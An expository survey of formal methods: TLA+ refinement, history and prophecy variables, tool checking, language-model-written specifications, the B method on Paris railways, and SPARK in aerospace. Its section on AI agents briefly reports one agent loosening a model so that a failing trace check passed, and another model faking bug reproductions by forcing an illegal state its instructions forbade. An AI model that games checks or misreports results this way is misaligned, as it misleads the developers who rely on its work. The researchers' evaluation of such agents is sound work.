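In Abrial's bridge model, a driver could wait on the island forever, because Event-B's standard obligations do not require anything to happen eventually. In Leslie Lamport's language TLA+, such a requirement is part of the specification, which is a single logical formula about everything a system does over time. One system refines another if its formula implies the other's.

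### Behaviours and stuttering

A *behaviour* is an infinite sequence of states. Lamport and Merz (2020), in *Prophecy Made Simple*, let every state assign a value to every possible variable, including variables that have nothing to do with the system. A specification is true of some behaviours and false of others, and it leaves unrelated variables free. It usually has the form

Init ∧ □[Next]_v ∧ L.

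Init describes the possible first states. Next is an *action*, a formula that relates the values before a step to the primed values after it. The sign □ means "always", and v is the list of the system's variables. A step satisfies [Next]_v if it satisfies Next or leaves every variable in v unchanged. L is a liveness condition.

For a clock that shows only the hour, the first two parts are:

(hr = 12) ∧ □[hr′ = if hr = 12 then 1 else hr + 1]_hr

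A step that leaves hr unchanged is a *stuttering step*. The hour clock's formula must allow such steps if a clock that also shows minutes is to implement it. Of every 60 steps the second clock takes, 59 change only the minute. If the formula required hr to change at every step, those 59 steps would violate it, even though the hour display works correctly. Every step of the second clock is either an hour step or a stuttering step, and the formula allows both, so the second clock implements the first.

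TLA+ represents a stopped system as one that stutters forever, so the formula above is also true of a clock that stops at 3. Specifications usually exclude this by requiring *weak fairness*, which means that if a Next step stays possible forever, one eventually occurs. If the minute clock satisfies this condition, so does its hour display, because the minutes keep reaching 59. Weak fairness doesn't limit how long a step takes in real time, so a clock that takes a year for each tick would also satisfy it.

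### Implementation as implication

Most specifications have *internal variables*, which help describe the behaviour but which a user cannot observe. TLA+ hides an internal variable y with a special "there exists", written here as ∃ y : F. This formula is true of a behaviour if one can make F true by choosing a value of y for each state, adding or removing stuttering steps if necessary.

Let C be the concrete specification, with external variables x and internal variables y. Let A be the abstract one, with the same external variables and internal variables z. C implements A if

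(∃ y : C) ⇒ (∃ z : A).

To prove this, one has to find values of z for every behaviour of C. A *refinement mapping* gives them as an expression f, which uses only x and y. As before, F[z\f] means F with f in place of z. The proof has three parts:

1. **Initial states map to initial states:** Init_C ⇒ Init_A[z\f].
2. **Each step maps to an allowed step or a stutter:** Inv ∧ Inv′ ∧ Next_C ⇒ Next_A[z\f] ∨ (x and f stay the same).
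3. **Liveness carries over:** Init_C ∧ □[Next_C]_(x,y) ∧ L_C ⇒ L_A[z\f].

Inv is an invariant of C that limits the second part to states the system can reach. The first two parts concern single states and steps, while the third concerns whole behaviours, so it needs different proof methods.

### The MinMax example

*Auxiliary Variables in TLA+* (Lamport and Merz, 2017) illustrates this with a server that responds to each integer a user enters. The server answers Hi if the integer is the largest so far, Lo if it is the smallest, Both if it is both and None if it is neither. The external variables are x, which contains the latest input or answer, and turn, which shows whether the user or the server acts next.

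The specification MinMax1 stores all earlier inputs in a set y. MinMax2 stores only the smallest and largest inputs, in the variables min and max, which start at ∞ and −∞.

| Input | Answer | y in MinMax1 | min and max in MinMax2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Both | {5} | 5 and 5 |
| 8 | Hi | {5, 8} | 5 and 8 |
| 6 | None | {5, 6, 8} | 5 and 8 |
| 3 | Lo | {3, 5, 6, 8} | 3 and 8 |

MinMax1 implements MinMax2 under a refinement mapping that sets min to the least element of y and max to the greatest. If y is empty, it sets min to ∞ and max to −∞.

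- **Initial states.** The set y is empty, so the mapping gives ∞ and −∞.
- **The user enters a number.** This step leaves y unchanged, so min and max also stay the same, as MinMax2 requires.
- **The server answers.** MinMax1 adds x to y. The new least element is x if x is at most the old one, and otherwise the old one. MinMax2 updates min by the same rule, and max works the same way. Both servers then compare x with the same two numbers and give the same answer.
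- **Liveness.** Suppose both specifications require the server to answer eventually. In both, an answer is possible exactly when it is the server's turn, so the condition carries over.

The third check needs the invariant that y contains only integers and that x is an integer whenever it is the server's turn. Without this invariant, the proof would also have to cover a state in which the server is about to add the word None to y, and None is neither larger nor smaller than 5.

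MinMax2 also implements MinMax1, since users see the same answers from both, but this time there is no refinement mapping. Suppose one user enters 5, 8 and 6, and another enters 5, 8 and 7. MinMax2 ends in the same state both times, with min = 5, max = 8 and the answer None. In MinMax1, y is {5, 6, 8} after the first inputs and {5, 7, 8} after the second, and no expression in the variables of MinMax2 can equal both.

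The solution is to add a *history variable* h to MinMax2. It starts as the empty set, and each step that produces an answer also sets h′ = h ∪ {x}. Nothing else in the specification depends on h, so the other variables behave as before, and programmers do not have to implement h. The mapping is then y ← h.

The program that computed a mean from *sum* and *count* also discarded its inputs, but it needed no extra variable because its gluing invariant was a relation. A refinement mapping is a function, so a history variable has to supply the missing information.

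### Predicting the next step

A history variable helps if the abstract specification stores more about the past than it needs. Sometimes it instead makes a choice earlier than it needs to, like the coin machine that picked its bit when the user inserted the coin. Data refinement handles such cases with backward simulation, and TLA+ with a *prophecy variable*.

In the example from Lamport and Merz, the variable x is either an integer that someone has just sent or the value NotInt, which means the receiver is ready for the next one. The specification SendInt1 has only this variable, and any integer may come next. SendInt2 also has an internal variable z, which contains the next integer before anyone sends it. The two specifications allow the same behaviours of x. But when x is NotInt, z could be any integer, so no expression in x gives the value of z.

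The prophecy variable p, added to SendInt1, predicts the next integer. It may start as any integer. A send step is possible only if it sends the value p, and it then sets p to any integer as the next prediction. A receive step leaves p unchanged. The mapping sets z to p when x is NotInt, and to NotInt otherwise:

| Step | x | p | z under the mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | NotInt | 4 | 4 |
| Send | 4 | 9 | NotInt |
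| Receive | NotInt | 9 | 9 |
| Send | 9 | 1 | NotInt |

Adding p does not exclude any behaviour of x, since every sequence of sent integers has a sequence of correct predictions. In other specifications, a prophecy variable may predict a step that can never happen. The system then stops, which is harmless because the safety part of a specification always allows stopping. A liveness condition that forbids stopping excludes behaviours with impossible predictions and keeps those with correct predictions.

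Martín Abadi and Lamport introduced prophecy variables in *The Existence of Refinement Mappings*, first presented in 1988. These were elegant and resembled history variables with time running backwards, but Lamport and Merz admit that they could never define one for a realistic system. Their new kind, published in a journal in 2022, predicts which of several possible actions will happen next and can contain many predictions at once. Suppose a program may process or discard each number in a queue, while the abstract version cannot discard any. If the queue is 3, 2, 1, 4, 7 and the program is predicted to process only 3 and 4, the mapping gives the abstract queue 3, 4.

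The 1988 variables also added stuttering steps. An hour clock, for example, implements a minute clock whose minutes are hidden, but a mapping needs 59 extra steps between changes of the hour. Lamport and Merz add these steps with a separate *stuttering variable* that counts them down.

A realistic example is a simplified version of an algorithm by Yehuda Afek and colleagues. Several writers each have a register, and a reader must return a snapshot of all the registers at a single moment. It reads them one by one in repeated rounds until two consecutive rounds agree. Suppose the reader is in its second round and has just read writer W's register when W writes a new value. If nothing else changes, the two rounds agree and the snapshot contains W's old value, so the abstract read must have happened before W's write. If another writer changes a register that the reader has not yet reached, the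 reader must continue and returns W's new value, so the abstract read must have happened after W's write. The order of the abstract read and W's write therefore depends on what happens after W writes.

### When a mapping exists

Abadi and Lamport also proved a completeness theorem. If C implements A and three conditions hold, one can add history and prophecy variables to C so that a refinement mapping exists.

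- **Machine closure** (of C). Every finite run that obeys Init and Next can continue in a way that also satisfies the liveness condition. This fails if, for example, Next lets a robot turn left or right at a fork, but the liveness condition requires it to reach a room that only the left path leads to. The liveness condition then forbids a turn that Next allows.
- **Finite invisible nondeterminism** (of A). After any finite visible run, there are only finitely many possibilities for what the internal variables have done, ignoring stuttering. This fails if a hidden counter may start at any whole number.
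- **Internal continuity** (of A). If the visible part of an infinite behaviour is allowed, and every finite piece of the behaviour is allowed with its internal variables included, then the whole behaviour is allowed. This fails if a hidden flag must show from the start whether the system will ever stop. A behaviour that runs forever with the flag at "will stop" is wrong as a whole, but no finite piece of it reveals the mistake.

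The newer theory does not need these conditions. Lamport and Merz use *prophecy constants*, which hold a single prediction about the entire behaviour and are essentially Wim Hesselink's eternity variables. Suppose x counts up from 0 and eventually stops. The abstract version has a hidden counter y that starts at some whole number and falls by 1 whenever x rises. The mapping y ← n − x works if the prophecy constant n is a number that x never exceeds.

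The general proof, however, puts a complete behaviour of the system into the constant. Lamport and Merz point out that this defeats the purpose of refinement mappings, which is to reason about one step at a time. In practice they prefer prophecy variables that make repeated, smaller predictions.

### Checking a refinement with TLC and TLAPS

To check a refinement, the user writes the mapping into the concrete specification. In MinMax1, this takes a few lines:

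```
least    == IF y = {} THEN Infinity ELSE setMin(y)
greatest == IF y = {} THEN MinusInfinity ELSE setMax(y)

M == INSTANCE MinMax2 WITH min <- least, max <- greatest

THEOREM Spec => M!Spec
```

M!Spec is the specification of MinMax2 with these expressions in place of min and max. The user has to supply them because the tools could not work with hidden variables directly, at least as of Lamport and Merz's 2017 report.

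To use the model checker TLC, the user replaces the infinite set of integers with a small one, such as {1, 2, 3}. TLC then generates every state that MinMax1 can reach. For each step, it calculates the mapped values of min and max and tests whether MinMax2 allows the change. If not, TLC prints the steps that led to the violation. As with ProB, a successful run checks the refinement only for the small set.

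TLAPS, the TLA+ proof system, can prove the theorem for all integers. A TLAPS proof is a tree of claims. In *Towards Language Model Guided TLA+ Proof Automation*, Zhou and Tripakis (2025) give the example that if x and y are integers with 0 < y < x and x + y + xy = 80, then x = 26. The proof has two sub-claims, that (x + 1)(y + 1) = 81 and that this implies x = 26. TLAPS passes each to an automatic or interactive prover such as Z3, Zenon or Isabelle, and checks that the two together imply the main claim. For a refinement, the claims at the top of the tree are the invariant and the three parts of the mapping proof.

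### From a checked design to running code

*Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) reports that Amazon has used TLA+ since 2011 on its database DynamoDB and its storage services S3 and EBS, and that Microsoft has used it on the database Cosmos DB. *SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) also lists Nvidia, Google and Oracle as users, and estimates that an expert takes months or years to write a model of a real system.

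Unlike a B development, most of this work does not end in generated code. Tools such as PGo, which generates Go programs, are exceptions, but programmers usually write the code by hand and keep changing it, so a correct design does not rule out mistakes in the code.

*Trace validation* can reveal differences between a TLA+ model and the code. Programmers add logging statements that record each action and the values of the relevant variables while the system runs. TLC then compares the log with the model, one event at a time. If the model allows no step that matches the next event, the model and the code differ at that point.

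*Specula* (Cheng, Su et al., 2026) gives an example from the database ScyllaDB, which uses Raft, a protocol for keeping identical logs on several servers. When a server receives the number of entries the others have agreed on, it marks that many as final, but never more than it has itself. If the model left out this limit, validation would fail when a server with 5 entries received the number 7, because the code would record 5 and the model would predict 7.

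Checking a model against recorded runs is much weaker than a refinement proof, because it covers only those runs. It also cannot detect a model that is too permissive. For Kudu, another Raft program, an AI agent repaired a failing model by letting a server overwrite the end of its log unconditionally. The repaired model accepted the recorded trace, but it allowed a delayed message to delete a committed entry. Only model checking against an invariant revealed the mistake. Cheng and colleagues therefore always combine trace checking with model checking.

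### Language models that write TLA+

In 2025, language models could write TLA+ specifications for small programs but not large ones. *SysMoBench* gives a language model the source code of a real system and scores the TLA+ it writes on syntax, whether TLC can run it, trace validation and known invariants. For a 213-line lock, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 100% on all four. For a 2,159-line Raft program, TLC could run only 25% of the actions in its specification without errors, and it scored 8% on trace validation. The other three language models failed at the syntax. Across the benchmark, the generated specifications violated 42% of the liveness properties but only 8% of the safety properties.

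*Specula* (2026) runs a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, in a loop. Agents read the code, write a TLA+ model and invariants, validate the model against traces, and run TLC. If TLC finds a violation, the agents try to reproduce it in the real program. Cheng and colleagues report 249 bugs in 48 open-source systems, 207 of them new. They had reported 89 to the developers, who had confirmed 68 and fixed 24. One of the 249 is a deadlock in a library of the GCC compiler that had gone unnoticed since 2021. The median cost per system was $57, and the median time was 3.7 hours.

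The loop seems to matter as much as the language model. In five of the systems, Specula found 62 bugs, while the same model found 2 without the loop and 3 with only the standard TLA+ tools. Specula found 10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.6 also produced six fake reproductions by putting the running program into an illegal state, which its instructions forbade. These are the developers' own figures, and largely the same group built *SysMoBench*, but the bug confirmations come from outside the group.

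Specula reverses the direction of refinement by deriving the specification from finished code. The agents cited code or comments as evidence for 87% of its invariants. If the programmers misunderstood what the system was supposed to do, the invariants may contain the same mistake. Fewer than 1% of the invariants are liveness properties.

Language models do worse at writing a specification from a plain English description, which is closer to the start of a refinement. *TLA+-Bench* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models on 100 specifications. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote valid syntax in 87% of cases, but TLC accepted only 16% of its specifications. TLC could not run one specification, of an hour clock, because the model had added a constant that the prepared test did not define and had given the main formula a name the test did not expect. When the researchers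 supplied the expected names, the success rate rose to 26%.

Some of the accepted specifications were also nearly empty. Of the 30 that TLC accepted from the three strongest models, 9 never left their initial state and another 9 were checked only for the types of their variables. All six models date from before 2026, so newer ones may do better. An earlier test by much the same team had a success rate of 8.6% with one style of prompt and 0% with three others, but the researchers attribute the zeros to file errors during the runs, so the difference is weak evidence about the prompts.

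A language model's mistakes are less dangerous in proofs because TLAPS checks the result. Zhou and Tripakis's system asks the model only for sub-claims, since models that wrote whole proofs often made syntax errors. TLAPS checks that the sub-claims imply the goal and then tries to prove each one. If any remain unproved, the system splits them in the same way. On 119 theorems, including some about distributed protocols, this worked better than either TLAPS alone or a language model that wrote whole proofs. A bad sub-claim wastes time but cannot make a false theorem count as proved, provided TLAPS and its provers are sound.

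## Railways: driverless trains and signalling

The B method had its first large industrial success on the railways of Paris. In the 1980s RER line A, a regional line through the city, was so crowded that its operator RATP had to run trains closer together than the signals allowed. Its solution was SACEM, a system that compares a train's speed with a safe limit and applies the emergency brake if the train exceeds it. *An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods* (Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston, 1993) reports that SACEM cut the interval between trains from 150 seconds to 120, raising capacity from 24 trains an hour to 30. This spared Paris the cost of building another line. SACEM was the first French railway system in which software had a safety-critical role.

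### SACEM: proof added to finished code

The SACEM engineers first wrote and tested their software in the usual way. According to Bonvoisin's *25 Years of Formal Methods at RATP* (2016), unsafe behaviour appeared during trials on the line, after validation had ended. Experts then used Hoare's method, writing a precondition and a postcondition for each procedure by hand. Their proofs exposed bugs that the tests had missed, some of them safety-critical. Abrial was one of the software experts on the project.

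Craigen and colleagues report 120,000 hours of formal work for 9,000 lines of verified code, or about 13 hours per line, and the developers saved nothing on testing. The certification authorities also wanted evidence that the postconditions were right, since a procedure can meet a wrong postcondition. Dehbonei and Mejia (1994), in *Formal development of software in railways safety critical systems*, report that the engineers then wrote a B specification of the finished modules and derived new postconditions from it that were more complete than the handwritten ones.

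So the specification came last, when it could no longer guide the code. GEC Alsthom, the lead contractor, decided to use B from the start for safety-critical functions in later projects. Dehbonei and Mejia describe three: a speed-control system of about 3,000 lines, another of 19,000 lines for French main lines, and an interlocking of 3,000 lines. (An *interlocking* sets switches and signals so that a train gets only a safe route.) One of their invariants for speed control is:

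current_speed > maximum_allowed_speed ⇒ emergency_brake = TRUE

Suppose a train is travelling at 50 km/h under a limit of 60 when a track beacon transmits a new limit of 40. An operation that only stores the new limit violates the invariant that the brake is on whenever the train exceeds its limit, so its proof obligation fails until the operation also applies the brake. Craigen and colleagues report that in one early project, the main-line team sacrificed part of the proof to meet its deadlines.

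### Météor

In 1993 RATP paid to have B's tools turned into an industrial product, Atelier B. It then required Matra Transport International (later part of Siemens) to use B for Météor, the driverless line 14 of the Paris metro, which opened in October 1998.

Météor had to control driverless trains alongside trains that had a driver and no special equipment. Boulanger and Gallardo (2000), in *Validation and verification of METEOR safety software*, describe three kinds of computer: one for the whole line, one for each section of track, and one on board each equipped train. All three ran safety-critical software.

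The most important safety function prevented collisions. A track sensor detects only that a train is somewhere on a stretch of track, so the software divided each stretch into shorter *virtual blocks*. In every cycle, it calculated which blocks a train might occupy from the sensors, light barriers, position messages from equipped trains and the result of the previous cycle. It then gave each automatic train a target, a point the train must not pass. If the software marked an occupied block as free, it could give the next train a target beyond the train in front.

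Matra's engineers developed the safety-critical software in B and generated the Ada code from it. Their own account is *Météor: A Successful Application of B in a Large Project*, by Behm, Benoît and colleagues (1999). The main figures are:

| Measure | Météor |
|---|---|
| B components | 1,150 |
| Lines of B | 115,000 |
| Proof obligations | 27,800 |
| Proved automatically | 92% |
| Proved interactively | 2,254 |
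| Lines of Ada generated from B | 86,000 |

Boulanger and Gallardo give 150,000 lines of Ada, but their figure includes the data that describe the track and trains.

The project depended on better provers. The share of obligations proved automatically rose from 35% to 80% between releases of the tool, and reached 92% only after Matra customised the prover. At 35%, a project of this size would have left about 18,000 obligations for people to prove, rather than the 2,254 that remained. At 16 a day, the rate Lecomte later estimated, that would have taken more than 1,100 working days instead of about 140. Faster proof also brought a risk, since validators found that some of the proof rules were faulty.

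Matra dropped unit tests, which run one procedure on selected inputs, and integration tests, which run several modules together, because the proofs covered every input and every call between B modules. It kept only tests of complete functions. People still had to compare the abstract B model with the written requirements, because these were in ordinary language and could not be used in a proof.

### The claim of no bugs

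Behm and colleagues reported that nobody had found a bug in the proved software during testing or early service. Lecomte (2007), in *Formal Methods in Safety-Critical Railway Systems*, added that the software was still at version 1.0 nine years after the opening. Bonvoisin wrote in 2016 that the software had not needed to be modified since entering service.

None of these sources is neutral. Behm and colleagues worked for the manufacturer, Lecomte works for the company that sells Atelier B, and RATP had funded the tool. But RATP would have had to answer for an accident, so its account of the service record deserves some trust.

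RATP ran its own validation in parallel with Matra, using different methods. Its engineers modelled each function separately, derived tests from the models and ran more than 5,000 of them on a simulator. Boulanger and Gallardo report 400 safety criticisms of the specifications and 110 anomalies in the safety-critical software, over three versions in three applications. Matra corrected all the safety-critical anomalies before the final release.

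Boulanger and Gallardo do not classify the 110 anomalies by cause. Some may have been mistakes in the specification, which a correct refinement reproduces in the code. Others may come from versions whose proofs were incomplete. The anomalies are hard to reconcile with the broad claim that functional testing found nothing, but they are compatible with the narrower claim that the released software did what its specification required. In 1998, RATP's Claude Hennebert said more cautiously that the software was "almost perfect the first time", a remark that appears in CLEARSY's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024).

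Météor also had protection against errors that a B proof does not cover. Its coded processors stored values redundantly. In a much simplified version, the processor multiplies every number by 97, so the system can detect a fault that leaves a number not divisible by 97 and stop the train. Two separate translators turned B into code, in case one contained a bug. The good record is therefore due to the proof and these protections together, and nobody built a version of Météor without B for comparison. The closest comparison is SACEM, where the proof came after the code. Bonvoisin reports no unsafe behaviour there in 26 years of operation, so service records alone cannot show that building with proof made line 14 safer than proving afterwards would have.

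### From Paris to other metros

Siemens later used B for all its vital train-control software, including the system for New York's Canarsie line. In *B in Large-Scale Projects*, Essame and Dolle consider B cheaper than conventional development once validation is included, though this is again a manufacturer's judgement. An automatic shuttle at Charles de Gaulle airport needed 150,000 lines of code. By 2020, Alstom's Urbalis 400, which also contains software developed in B, was running on more than 100 metros with 1,250 km of line, according to Lecomte and colleagues. Both manufacturers reuse their B models from one metro to the next, so later customers do not pay for a complete new proof.

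Independent surveys confirm that railways are unusual in this respect. *Formal Methods in Industry* (ter Beek, 2024) counts them among the well-known successes and collects testimonies from industrial users, which show that companies use these methods but not how often projects fail or are abandoned. Railway developers also use other methods. Ferrari and ter Beek list the Rio de Janeiro metro control system, whose developers used the modelling tools Simulink and Stateflow.

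### Platform doors

Platform screen doors keep passengers off the track, but a door that opens when no train is there can kill someone. On line 14, the trains signal the doors to open. RATP also wanted doors on line 13, where it could not modify the trains, so the controller had to infer from platform sensors whether a train had stopped and opened its doors.

Lecomte's company ClearSy first used B to model the whole system, including the platform, and found dangerous behaviour in early scenarios. The original plan relied on two independent image-recognition algorithms, but ClearSy judged this too risky for the short schedule and chose infrared, laser and radar sensors instead. Because the first B models did not depend on any particular sensors, the team could reuse them and prove that the new design met the same requirements.

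The models had 3,500 lines and about 1,000 proof obligations. Atelier B proved 90% of these automatically, and the team proved the rest in two days. However, the industrial controller's certificate required programmers to enter the code through a graphical editor. They could not use a certified code generator, so they still had to test the program.

The doors served about 96,000 trains in an eight-month trial without a fault. The target was a failure probability below one in ten million, which no trial of this length could confirm. Even if the doors failed on average once in 32,000 trains, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no failure in 96,000. The B model assumed that nothing disturbed the sensors. A separate safety team estimated how often disturbances would occur, and the trial partly served to check those estimates.

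ClearSy then designed a door controller for line 1 to SIL 4, the highest of the four *safety integrity levels* that railway engineers use. Another of its controllers entered service in Stockholm in 2017.

### Checking the track data

Train-control software is usually generic, so that a manufacturer can install the same program on many lines. Data files describe each line's tracks, switches and signals. The proof of the program assumes that these data have certain properties, for example that every switch has exactly one default position. If the file leaves out a switch, the proof does not establish how trains will behave there.

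On Météor, RATP checked the generated data by working backwards from them to reconstruct the description of the line, then comparing the result with the original description. Boulanger and Gallardo say that this step alone revealed a great many errors.

Siemens at first checked such properties with Atelier B, but its prover was not made for tables with thousands of entries. For the metro in San Juan, Puerto Rico, it could not handle about 80 of some 300 properties, mostly because it ran out of memory. Engineers checked these by hand, which took about a month of work. Leuschel, Falampin and colleagues, in *Automated Property Verification for Large Scale B Models with ProB*, tried ProB instead. The data are finite and known, so ProB can simply calculate whether each property is true:

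| Metro line | Properties checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| San Juan | about 300 | the errors Siemens had already found by hand |
| Paris line 1 (one component) | 2,024 | 12 problems, in under five minutes |
| São Paulo line 4 | over 2,500 | errors that the existing process had missed |

San Juan was close to a blind test, because Siemens had not told the researchers that the data contained errors. At first they suspected a bug in ProB. One false property concerned *track circuits*, the sections of track in which a sensor detects trains. Circuit 19 was marked as containing a switch, but no switch's list of circuits included it.

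Engineers have since applied this kind of checking well beyond Siemens. Lecomte and colleagues describe projects with 100,000 items of data and 1,000 rules, where checking used to take about six months by hand and now takes minutes by computer. People still have to write the rules, some of which are ten pages long, and independent engineers have to review and test them.

### Proving the safety of a whole railway

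A railway can be unsafe even when its software and data are correct, if two subsystems are designed on different assumptions. The argument that trains will not collide is roughly that each train determines its position, the track computer reserves enough space around that position, and no train passes the limit it receives. Suppose the onboard computer guarantees the train's position to within 10 metres, but the track computer is designed for an error of at most 5 metres. Each program can meet its own specification, yet the reserved space may be too short.

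ClearSy has used Event-B to prove arguments of this kind. An early model of a whole signalling system was long and still lacked necessary details, such as how a train measures distance. The engineers then switched to separate models, each one or two pages long. They first used this approach for the new train control on line 7 of the New York subway, and finished the proof in 2012. A second New York project took half the effort because the team could reuse models.

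RATP started a similar project in 2016, for a train-control system in which equipment from different suppliers is interchangeable. It is hard to show that the safety argument for such a system is complete, because no single company knows every part. Bonvoisin thought that RATP had by then almost mastered safety-critical software but was far from mastering whole systems. In the medium term, RATP's engineers aimed to derive the requirements for each subsystem in Event-B and then prove that the finished software meets them.

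Researchers have also modelled the European Train Control System (ETCS), a common standard for trains that cross borders. Several Event-B models cover Hybrid Level 3, a variant that divides the track into virtual sections, as Météor did. Ferrari and ter Beek also mention a verification of ETCS that used the model checker NuSMV instead of Event-B.

### What the railway standard asks for

European suppliers follow a common standard for railway software, which for two decades was EN 50128. It highly recommended formal methods for SIL 3 and SIL 4 but also accepted processes based entirely on testing. European procurement law prevented RATP from requiring B, so its tenders asked for B or another method with equivalent proving power. Some suppliers chose tools that generate code from models but do not prove it correct.

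RATP responded by proving properties of the finished software. Its method, PERF, translates a supplier's code into a formal model and looks for a proof or a counterexample for each safety requirement. Bonvoisin says every use of PERF revealed unsafe bugs that validation had missed, in time to fix them before the new control system entered service.

EN 50716 replaced EN 50128 in November 2023, according to the title page of the Norwegian edition, NEK's *Railway Applications* (2023). The change is still under way in national catalogues. In Slovakia, ÚNMS SR's *Railway Applications* (2024) sets 30 October 2026 as the date the old standard lapses. Parasoft, which sells testing tools, says that the new version keeps most of the old requirements and extends mandatory formal proof to SIL 1 and 2. "Mandatory" is doubtful, because the old standard only recommended formal methods even at the highest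 levels. A draft amendment, EVS's *Railway Applications* (2026), would clarify the provisions on artificial intelligence and machine learning but leave the technical requirements unchanged.

### Why railways suited the method

In the systems that Dehbonei and Mejia describe, a small operating system starts the safety program at regular intervals, and the program runs from beginning to end in a fixed order. It has no parallel processes, pointers or floating-point numbers. B handles such programs well, but Dehbonei and Mejia would not vouch for it on parallel ones. A railway line is also easy to describe with sets and relations, because it consists of sections, switches and the connections between them.

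Stopping a train usually makes it safe, so a program that brakes all the time satisfies the invariant for speed control. Such a program would be useless, but engineers can prove safety first and use tests to check that the trains run on time.

These features made B workable, but companies paid for it for other reasons. In the experience of Lecomte and colleagues, industry adopts a formal method only if a standard or a customer requires it, or if it makes some task about ten times faster. Data checking spread because it saved months of work. The proofs for Line 14 were done because RATP, after the experience with SACEM, made B a condition of the contract.

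## Aircraft, spacecraft and air traffic control

On Météor, a tool generated the safety-critical code from a proved B model. Most published aerospace projects take a looser approach. Engineers write a precise specification, design the program in small steps and write the code by hand, and a tool then proves selected properties of that code. The best-documented version comes from Praxis, a British software company that later became part of the engineering firm Altran. Praxis named its process Correctness by Construction, after the wider practice.

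### From Z to code

Barnes, Chapman and colleagues (2006), in *Engineering the Tokeneer Enclave Protection Software*, describe the process on Tokeneer, a system that controls entry to a secure room for the US National Security Agency (NSA):

| Step | Result | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | English text | Discussion and review with the customer |
| Specification | About 100 pages of Z | Proof by hand, and customer review |
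| Formal design | A refinement, also in Z | Refinement proof by hand, and customer review |
| Module design | A plan of the code's packages and data | Review |
| Code | SPARK | Proof with tools, and automatic analysis of data flow |
| Running system | Complete builds | Tests derived from the formal design |

The second Z document refines the first in the strict sense. For example, the specification left open which of several possible actions came first, and the design set the priorities.

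The step from Z to code is looser, because no law or tool turns a Z schema into a program. Engineers read the Z and write matching contracts for each procedure by hand. *The Value of Verification*, King, Hammond and colleagues' account of an earlier Praxis project, concedes that this might look like a weak link, but reports that very few of the detected errors arose there.

### SPARK

SPARK is a subset of the programming language Ada. IEEE SecDev's *SPARK Tutorial Slides* (2019) trace it to work at the University of Southampton in the 1970s. Its designers removed the features that make programs hard to reason about, originally including pointers, recursion and parallel tasks. They added *contracts*, which state a procedure's precondition and postcondition:

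```
procedure Increment (X : in out Integer)
  with Pre  => X < Integer'Last,
       Post => X = X'Old + 1;
```

If the body is X := X + 1, the tool generates two proof obligations. The new value of X must equal the old one plus 1, which is immediately true, and the addition must not exceed the largest integer the machine can store, which follows from the precondition. The tool calculates these obligations by working backwards from the postcondition, as Dijkstra did. On the early projects it proved only partial correctness, so engineers had to argue separately that loops end.

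Dross, Foliard and colleagues (2019), in *Climbing the Software Assurance Ladder*, distinguish five levels of SPARK use. At Stone, the code obeys SPARK's rules. At Bronze, it also never reads a variable before the variable has a value. At Silver, it also has no run-time errors, such as division by zero or an array index out of range. Gold adds proofs of key properties, and Platinum adds a proof of the complete specification. Altran uses Silver by default and considers Platinum only for the most critical software, where it still often relies on tests instead. Software described as "proved in SPARK" has therefore usually had much less proved about it than software refined from its specification.

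### SHOLIS: a helicopter landing aid

SHOLIS advises the crews of British naval ships on whether a helicopter can safely take off or land. It compares sensor readings with the limits for the chosen helicopter and operation, and sounds an alarm if conditions exceed them. Praxis wrote the software under a defence standard that required formal methods.

The program has 133,000 lines, of which 27,000 are Ada code, 74,000 are annotations for the SPARK tools, and the rest are comments or blank. The work took 19 person-years. The team wrote about 150 proofs about the Z documents, mostly by hand, which filled 500 pages. The code produced about 9,000 proof obligations, including 5,900 about run-time errors. Of these 9,000, the tools proved 6,800 automatically. The engineers proved functional correctness only for the most critical parts, but checked all the software for run-time errors, since a crash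 anywhere could disable the alarm.

King and colleagues, most of whom worked for Praxis, recorded where the team found faults and how much effort each phase took:

| Phase | Faults found | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Z proof | 16% | 2.5% |
| Unit test | 16% | 25% |
| Code proof | 5.5% | 4% |
| System validation test | 21.5% | 9.5% |

For the same effort, Z proof found ten times as many faults as unit testing. However, Z proof came first, when more faults remained, and spelling mistakes and dangerous errors count equally in this comparison. Code proof was at a disadvantage because much of it came after unit testing.

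The most serious faults that Z proof revealed were operations whose formulas were consistent but which did the wrong thing. The engineers noticed these mistakes because they had to understand the Z exactly to write a proof, so an automatic prover might well have missed them. Code proof also revealed a path through the program that broke a safety invariant. Once the developer understood the path, they could put the test system into an invalid state by pressing a few buttons.

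Unit tests found faults in two small but critical calculations with fractions. SPARK's proof rules could not describe rounding precisely enough to cover them. The team also found that the contracts at the top of the program became too large to manage, and that the device drivers at the bottom had no formal specification to be proved against.

Provers have improved much since the original SHOLIS project. Grazebrook (2016), in *systemsafety Digest, Vol 44, Issue 32*, cites a later experiment that reran the SHOLIS proofs on a 2013 computer. It took about 11 minutes and left 440 obligations open, whereas the original project needed weeks and left 2,200. Grazebrook, an engineer at Airbus, objects that this does not measure what matters most, which is how much working software a team produces for a given effort.

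### The C-130J transport aircraft

For the C-130J, a modernised military transport aircraft, Lockheed specified the mission computer's software in tables and coded it in SPARK. The tables were semi-formal, and nobody derived the code from them by refinement.

Amey (2002), in *Correctness By Construction*, gives a simplified example of an error from early in the project. A function decides whether to ring an alarm bell in the cockpit. There are three kinds of alert, but the code handles only two:

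```
if event = Warning then ring := True
elsif event = Advisory then ring := False
end if;
return ring
```

For the third kind, Caution, the function returns whatever value is in memory. The program treats most such values as True, which is the right answer for Caution, so tests usually pass. The engineers had searched for the original error for a week. After they converted the module to SPARK, the analysis found it in 20 minutes.

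Lockheed claimed that the project produced a tenth of the errors normal in the industry, was four times as productive as comparable earlier programmes, and completed formal testing at less than a fifth of the usual cost. Amey, who worked for Praxis, the company that sold SPARK, took these claims from Lockheed's own papers and presentations.

A separate analysis by Aerosystems International, commissioned by the UK Ministry of Defence, found potentially safety-critical errors in code that had already passed civil certification at Level A, the highest level. The SPARK code had a tenth as many remaining errors as the code in full Ada, which had a tenth as many as the code in C. This is stronger evidence than Lockheed's claims because it comes from outside the manufacturer. But different subcontractors had written different subsystems with different methods, so the language may not explain the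 whole difference.

Aerosystems also found no statistically significant difference in error rates between levels A and B. This raises doubts about the civil standard, because the main extra requirement at level A is a more thorough and expensive kind of test coverage.

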